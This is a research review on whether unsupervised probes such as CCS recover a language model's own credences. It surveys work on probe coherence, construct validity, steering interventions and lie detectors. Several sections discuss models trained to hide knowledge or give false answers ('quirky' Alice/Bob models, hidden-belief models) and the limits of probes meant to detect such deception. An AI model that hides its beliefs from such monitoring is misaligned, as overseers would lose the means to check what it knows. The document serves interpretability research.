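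Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each dataset. This is reasonable for sorting answers into two groups, but it makes a statement's probability depend on the other statements in its dataset. Suppose a text's score is 1 before normalisation. If the dataset's average score is 0, the score stays at 1 and the probe outputs 0.73. If the average is 2, the score becomes −1 and the probe outputs 0.27. The model's activations for the text are the same in both cases, so the two outputs cannot both be the model's credence.

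Later work on supervised probes has mixed results on whether a common truth direction exists for CCS to find. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones on different tasks. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the directions for two sets of trivia questions had a similarity above 0.7, and those probes transferred well. The activations also clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. The researchers concluded that information about truthfulness depends heavily on the task. However, cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in transfer, so the angles alone are weak support for that conclusion.

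By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that as models became more capable, the truth direction for affirmative statements became more similar to the one that also covers negated statements. Results from GPT-J and T5 may therefore understate convergence in current models. A common direction would make premise 2 more plausible, but an unsupervised method would still find it only if it were the most prominent direction.

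### One probe per layer, scored together

Researchers usually check agreement between probes after training. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose making it part of the training objective. They would train one probe per layer, apply all the probes to several phrasings of several related statements, and measure the distance, L*, from all the outputs together to the nearest set of values that obeys every law of probability.

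CCS is the smallest case. Let q be a probe's output for a statement and r its output for the negation. The nearest coherent pair is p and 1 − p, where p minimises

2(p − q)² + 2(1 − p − r)².

The minimum is at p = (q + 1 − r)/2, the averaged credence that CCS reports. Substituting this value back gives (q + r − 1)², the CCS consistency loss. L* extends the same calculation to more outputs.

Suppose probes at three layers give a statement credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and give its negation 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Each probe is consistent by itself, so the ordinary consistency loss is zero at every layer. But the nearest single credence is 0.7, and the joint score L* is 0.56. The joint score therefore detects a conflict between layers that training the probes separately would miss.

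Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs, if it has any, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe represents one heuristic. If L* is close to zero, we might say that the model has beliefs about the statements. If L* is large, either the model has no beliefs about them or the probes have found the wrong heuristics. Uncertainty is not a defect on this view, because probes that all assign 0.5 to a coin landing heads are coherent.

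This is a proposal, not an experimental result, and a low L* would be difficult to interpret. Training would reward agreement, so agreement on the training questions would be partly a result of the training, and only agreement on new questions would be informative. Even on new questions, probes that followed Alice at every layer would score well, and so would probes that always output 0.5, unless a second term rewards decisive answers, as in CCS.

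The joint credence also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose two layers assign a statement credences of 0.99 and 0.5. Hess and Levine consider two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probabilities. Under one version, the joint credence is the average of the two credences, about 0.75. Under the other, it is calculated from the geometric mean of the odds (99 to 1 and 1 to 1) and is about 0.91. Since the CCS loss does not fix each probe's scale, the layer with the longest θ could dominate the second kind of average for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence.

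### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they measure something they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two requirements they use. Measurements of the same thing should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with measurements of different things (discriminant validity). Two anxiety questionnaires that agree perfectly are no use if both also agree perfectly with a test of reading speed. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske popularized these requirements in 1959 with a method that measures several traits in several ways and compares all the correlations.

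The argument from agreement uses only the first requirement. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why the second requirement is separate, using a concept T and a distracting attribute N that are each 0 or 1. One score equals T and another equals T + 0.9N. The score T + 0.9N is at least 1 for every text that has the concept and at most 0.9 for every text that lacks it, so it ranks the texts perfectly, as T does. However, only T + 0.9N changes when N changes and T does not.

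Klein studied supervised probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent performance, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect. Checking that the probes responded to the service did not help, because every near-best probe did so almost fully, while their sensitivity to the food varied widely. Training on data in which the two opinions were uncorrelated removed much of the systematic effect.

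A probe can thus track a mixture of truth and something else, which the three hypotheses in the Bayesian example left out. If every CCS probe responded to both an answer's truth and its popularity, the probes could agree with each other, perform well on benchmarks, and be wrong mainly where the two conflict.

Canavan and colleagues' test on political statements is close to Campbell and Fiske's design because it has two uncorrelated properties and many methods for detecting them. Ideal probes for accuracy and for political leaning would agree on about half of the statements, but almost every method followed political leaning under both prompts. Those methods included few-shot prompting, which uses the model's output, and a probe trained with correct labels on number comparisons. They differ far more than two CCS seeds do, but still converged on the wrong property.

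In another test, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distractor to one of them at random. When the prompt reported that a professor favoured one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's view is more prominent in the activations. If so, agreement between methods depends on what else the prompt contains, and a benchmark without distractors does little to reveal this.

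Their ensembles used agreement between probes as a guide to the right answer, reversing the sign of any probe that disagreed with the group. Success therefore depended on most of the probes tracking the truth. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence worsened performance on the mathematics problems with the professor. Cluster normalisation, which had helped Laurito and colleagues on film reviews, made no appreciable difference on these problems.

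Another combination added the CCS loss to a supervised loss on number comparisons. The easy labels were meant to exclude irrelevant features while CCS adapted the probe to the harder task. The labels add a different kind of evidence, which training more CCS probes cannot provide. The combined loss sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable across the tests.

A last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A measure of credence in facts should give extreme values to the solutions and intermediate values to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean that a method treated both kinds of statement alike. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues,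 2026), which summarizes the tests, reports that one prompting method came to label all the politically liberal answers correct. Confident scores alone do not prove that a method has missed a model's credences, because the model might have firm political opinions. But CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics, and a score that does this is not a credence in either kind of statement.

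## What would show that a probe reads the model's own credence

To show that a probe reads a model's own credence, a researcher has to establish three claims. The first is that the activations contain a stable variable that the probe responds to. Stability isn't enough, because a score that separates mathematics from politics can be stable without being a credence. The second is that the variable behaves like a credence, obeying the laws of probability and rising with supporting evidence. The third is that the model uses the variable as a credence when it computes its output.

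A variable can meet many of the criteria on this list without being the model's credence. It could be the share of people who believe a statement, for example. A model trained on text by millions of people may well represent this share, because it helps to predict what they write. If everyone has consistent opinions on all the statements in question, the share obeys every law of probability, because each person's opinions describe one possible world. It would also score well on any benchmark of facts that most people know.

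### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. CCS training optimises only part of one:

| Criterion | What it requires | What CCS training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods, on questions the model should be able to answer | Nothing |
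| Coherence | Credences that obey the laws of probability and stay the same when the wording changes | The law for negation |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding that works across subjects | Nothing |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the role of a belief, to produce its output | Nothing |

Good results on the training pairs are therefore weak evidence of coherence, but conjunctions and paraphrases still provide an independent test. For a method like VINC, which also trains on paraphrases, only conjunctions do. Accuracy remains an independent test if researchers use different labels to set the probe's sign and to measure its accuracy.

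Herrmann and Levinstein would measure the accuracy of credences with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for reporting p is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. Someone with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The CCS loss is not strictly proper, because it rewards extreme outputs whatever the model's credence.

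Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model could track the truth differently for each subject, but then researchers could not read its beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that reverses its sign between subjects as two decoding methods, so a probe whose sign researchers choose separately for each dataset has not met this requirement.

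Use is the hardest to test. If a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". But the effect of editing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate credences, but they would write different things.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an analogy that shows why a probe's accuracy does not establish how the model uses the information the probe extracts. An investor has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong, so the investor reverses them and forecasts well. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle doesn't share them and keeps buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe can extract good predictions from activations that the model uses quite differently.

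### Low loss without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on short factual statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used three late layers of LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
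| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The probes' outputs were coherent and confident, but their accuracy was close to chance. The probes at layers 60 and 56 had learned which statement contained a negation, and those at layer 52 had learned some other feature unrelated to truth.

The probes in the table could detect the negation despite normalisation because they were small neural networks with a hidden layer. Normalisation stops a linear probe from scoring one group higher on average, but a hidden layer lets a probe also respond to differences in how the entries vary together. This is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% across the various methods Levinstein and Herrmann tried. Schouten and Bloem's results for cities also show that CCS does not always fail on simple facts.

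Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence could not have isolated truth anyway. For any statement x and property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals one. A probe could therefore satisfy the consistency requirement by tracking, for example, "true and commonly believed".

The example of a probe that checks whether a text is both true and commonly believed is weaker than it looks, because the probe has to treat a statement and its negation differently. If it applied the same check to both, a true statement that hardly anyone believes would get 0, and so would its negation, which is false. The outputs would sum to 0 instead of 1, giving a consistency loss of 1. To avoid this, the probe must detect which text is the negation and, for that text, output whether the original statement is false or not commonly believed. The share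 of people who believe a statement is a better example, because it needs no such adjustment and also obeys the probability laws for "and" and "or".

### Models that know one answer and give another

If a model always gives the answer it represents as true, nobody can tell whether a probe reads its knowledge or its next output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which the two sometimes differ. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Like the models in the VINC-S test, these answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69.

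The main test again uses probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much it closed the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (average AUROC 0.53) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (0.87). They also trained the unsupervised methods on all of both characters' questions.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
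|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 0.54 | 0.36 |

For CCS, these scores correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71 after training on Alice's questions and 0.58 after training on all the questions. The first result is fair evidence that CCS can find knowledge the model will not express. But training only on Alice's questions excludes the contexts in which the model answers falsely, and nobody can do that for a model that hides its knowledge. Training on all the questions is closer to the intended use of CCS, and CCS recovered little of the model's knowledge in that setting.

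A likely cause of the low score is that Bob's answers reverse within each contrast pair just as the truth does, which gives CCS another coherent feature to follow. A wrong choice of sign can't explain the score, because Mallen and colleagues set the sign in that test with correct labels. The knowledge was also still present, since a supervised probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts closed 98% of the gap.

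Even a perfect score would be ambiguous, because the correct answer is also the answer Alice would give. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from a character's beliefs by having three models play characters, such as a conspiracy theorist, who deny well-established facts. They tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses, and many of the probes failed, especially when a model gave both correct and incorrect answers under the same character's prompt. A probe that rates a character's falsehood as true may have missed the model's belief, or the model may have no separate belief on the matter while it is playing a part.

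In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to remove this doubt by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checking for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Two activation probes that had detected prompted lies did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although the check had favoured beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

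### Changing the activations

A more direct way to test whether the model uses what the probe reads is to alter the activations and see how the output changes. If the alteration changes a credence, related credences should change with it. Suppose a model has credence 0.5 that it rained last night, and its credence that the road is wet is 0.9 given rain and 0.2 given no rain, which makes 0.55 overall. Raising the credence in rain to 0.9, while leaving the conditional credences alone, should raise the credence in a wet road to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Adding a vector that merely made "yes" more likely would not produce the right changes across many such questions.

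In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026; first posted in 2025) ran a simpler test on 16 models and three sets of statements. They took an unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in" and shifted the activations at its last token along a probe's direction, once towards "true" and once away from it. They then measured the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length.

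The random ending controls for general disturbance. Suppose the shift towards "true" raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.4 and the opposite shift lowers it by 0.3, while the random ending goes up by 0.1 and down by 0.1. The effect specific to the correct answer is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. With shifts of three standard deviations of the probe's scores, the results were:

| Probe | Significant effects, out of 48 combinations of model and dataset | Average standardised effect |
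|---|---|---|
| Difference between true and false averages | 24 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 34 | 0.33 |
| Separate truth and negation directions | 40 | 0.41 |
| sAwMIL | 41 | 0.44 |

SAwMIL, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, looks for the tokens where a statement becomes true or false instead of relying on the last token. All four probes learned from labels, and none of them was CCS.

The results are good evidence that the model uses truth directions, but weaker evidence that these directions carry credences. The effect size is an absolute value, and the significance test counts both increases and decreases, so a shift towards "true" that made the correct answer less likely would also count as a success. A random ending is also an easy control to beat. A vector that made all country names more likely could raise "Latvia" above a random ending, and a comparison with "Estonia" would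 reveal this. The shift also comes before the statement is complete, so there is not yet a claim for the model to have a credence in.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe an intervention closer to what the use criterion requires. A researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model switches from the umbrella to a newspaper, the representation has affected a decision that depends on the belief.

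*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies all four criteria to linear probes on current language models. Accuracy was strong in large models, steering along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour, and training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate, which is a difficulty for CCS because it uses coherence to find its probe direction.

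A successful intervention also does not establish whose belief it changed. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue although it is red. Models correctly report both Anna's belief and the cup's actual colour. They appear to store the two colours in the same kind of "slot" and use a separate mechanism to select the one the question asks for. When the researchers copied the activations in the subspace that carried a character's belief to where the model reads off reality, the answer about reality moved 87% to 95% of the way to the inserted belief. Someone who found that subspace through its effect on factual answers could easily mistake it for a store of the model's own beliefs.

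### Different vectors with the same effect

Interventions do not single out a direction either. The argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from the fact that, for small shifts, adding a vector v to the activations changes the output scores by approximately Jv. Here J is a matrix that records how strongly each output score responds to each activation entry. If another vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

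J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

Adding any multiple of u to v therefore gives another vector with the same effect as v. Suppose activations have three entries, and later layers use only the sum of the first two. Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 5) then changes the output in the same way, even though (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles.

The experiments tested steering vectors for truthfulness and four other traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers compared the original vectors with copies that had a random perpendicular vector added. Classifiers gave the resulting texts similar scores, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, with differences below 0.27 standard deviations, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

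These measurements are less decisive than the algebra. In Qwen, adding the truthfulness vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 113, and switching to the perturbed version moved them by another 118. The model's outputs had clearly changed, even if the classifier rated the texts alike. In another test, the two versions differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on truthfulness, a gap the researchers attribute to noise in the classifier. They also estimated the number of ineffective directions from how little the activations vary along them, without checking that these are the directions for which Ju = 0.

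Shifting the activations by v changes the probe's score by θ·v, and infinitely many vectors give the same change, which still limits what steering can show about a probe. But a researcher can also try shifts with θ·v = 0, which leave the score unchanged. If some of these shifts change the model's conclusions as a change of credence would, the probe does not capture the whole credence, regardless of which vector is the right one to steer with.

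### Whether there is a credence to find

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, even if it represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant is not defective merely because one isn't. An internal state of a text predictor serves its function if it improves the predictions, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that best. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could change this by making it the function of some internal states to be true. If so, the same CCS procedure might read beliefs in a chat model and something else in the base model it was fine-tuned from.

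Levinstein and Herrmann reject a related argument, that a system which only predicts words cannot track truth. They argue that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. This is a good reply to anyone who infers what a model represents from its training objective alone. It is a weaker reply to Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a text predictor may contain an accurate model of the world and deny only that this amounts to belief.

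Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by its next-token probabilities. On that definition, a probe on a hidden layer could at best predict the credence. If the probe and the output probabilities disagreed, the probe would be wrong, so the definition rules out the hidden knowledge that CCS aims to find.

Behaviour alone cannot show that a probe reads the model's own credence. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs can explain any behaviour, and concludes that attributing beliefs requires some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe. The standard need not require perfection. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a listener objects that a model's numbers may not behave like real probabilities, and the speaker replies that people's numbers often don't either.

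One number per statement may also not be enough. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allow a statement to be neither true nor false for a model that has too little support for either the statement or its negation. Their examples use invented places, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A CCS probe that reported support of 0.1 for this and 0.1 for its negation would have a consistency loss of 0.64. A defender of ordinary credences can use 0.5 for each to express ignorance, but that would not distinguish a statement about an invented city from one about a fair coin toss.

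Their separate probes for "true" and "false" had directions that were far from exact opposites, which they take as evidence against a single truth axis. But part of this could come from the training. Suppose truth has a single axis, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and unknown ones at (0, 1). With equal numbers of each, the vector from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, −0.5), and the corresponding vector for the false group is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine similarity of these vectors is −0.8 instead of −1.

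Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how coherent such three-way scores are in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used sAwMIL probes to assign probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" to a statement P, to another statement x, and to the conditional "Given x, P". They then calculated the smallest adjustment that would make the nine numbers fit a single probability distribution. The median root-mean-square adjustment ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects, though exact coherence was uncommon. An adjustment of 0.062 could mean changing two of the nine numbers by 0.13 each and leaving the rest as they are.

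This coherence is encouraging, but much of it may come from the labels. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow a fixed truth table. If every output matched its label exactly, the outputs would be perfectly coherent whatever the model believed.

Their behavioural result is harder to explain this way. They called a belief stable if its probability stayed high when the probe read it together with other statements that the model did not reject. In 83% of model-subject combinations, less stable beliefs changed more than stable ones of similar probability when a user repeatedly challenged the model. So the scores predict something about the model's behaviour that neither the labels nor coherence guarantees. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that features of the statements or of the shared measuring method could explain some of the similarity between models.

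### Reporting a range

Researchers can also report every credence that an acceptable probe assigns to a statement, instead of choosing a single probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of reporting for explanations in general. The standard for "acceptable" has to include more than low CCS loss. Otherwise the classifiers that Farquhar and colleagues constructed would all qualify, and almost every statement would have a range of credences from near 0 to near 1. A reasonable standard, fixed in advance, might require good accuracy on known facts with the same sign throughout, low loss on new pairs, and correct handling of conjunctions. Researchers would also need to set every probe's scale by the same rule.

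Suppose five probes, each trained with a different template, meet this standard:

| Probe | "Copper conducts electricity" | "Most people benefit from taking multivitamins" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Range | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

The choice of probe hardly matters for copper, but it changes the yes/no answer for multivitamins, where three probes give "yes" and two give "no". The average of 0.52 would hide this disagreement, because five probes that all output 0.52 would have the same average. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that even a single score of 0.5 is ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to classify the statement.

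Probes can rank two statements the same way even when their credences vary widely. If all five probes handle "or" correctly, each gives "Most people benefit from taking multivitamins or vitamin D" at least as much credence as the statement about multivitamins alone. The ranges for the two statements might still overlap almost completely, so researchers should publish each probe's credences along with the ends of the range to show that the order is consistent.

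Adding another acceptable probe can widen a range but never narrow it, so a team can make its results look precise by training few probes or by varying only the seed. For example, if every prompt includes Alice's stated opinion, the range over seeds could be very narrow, and adding templates without that opinion would widen it.
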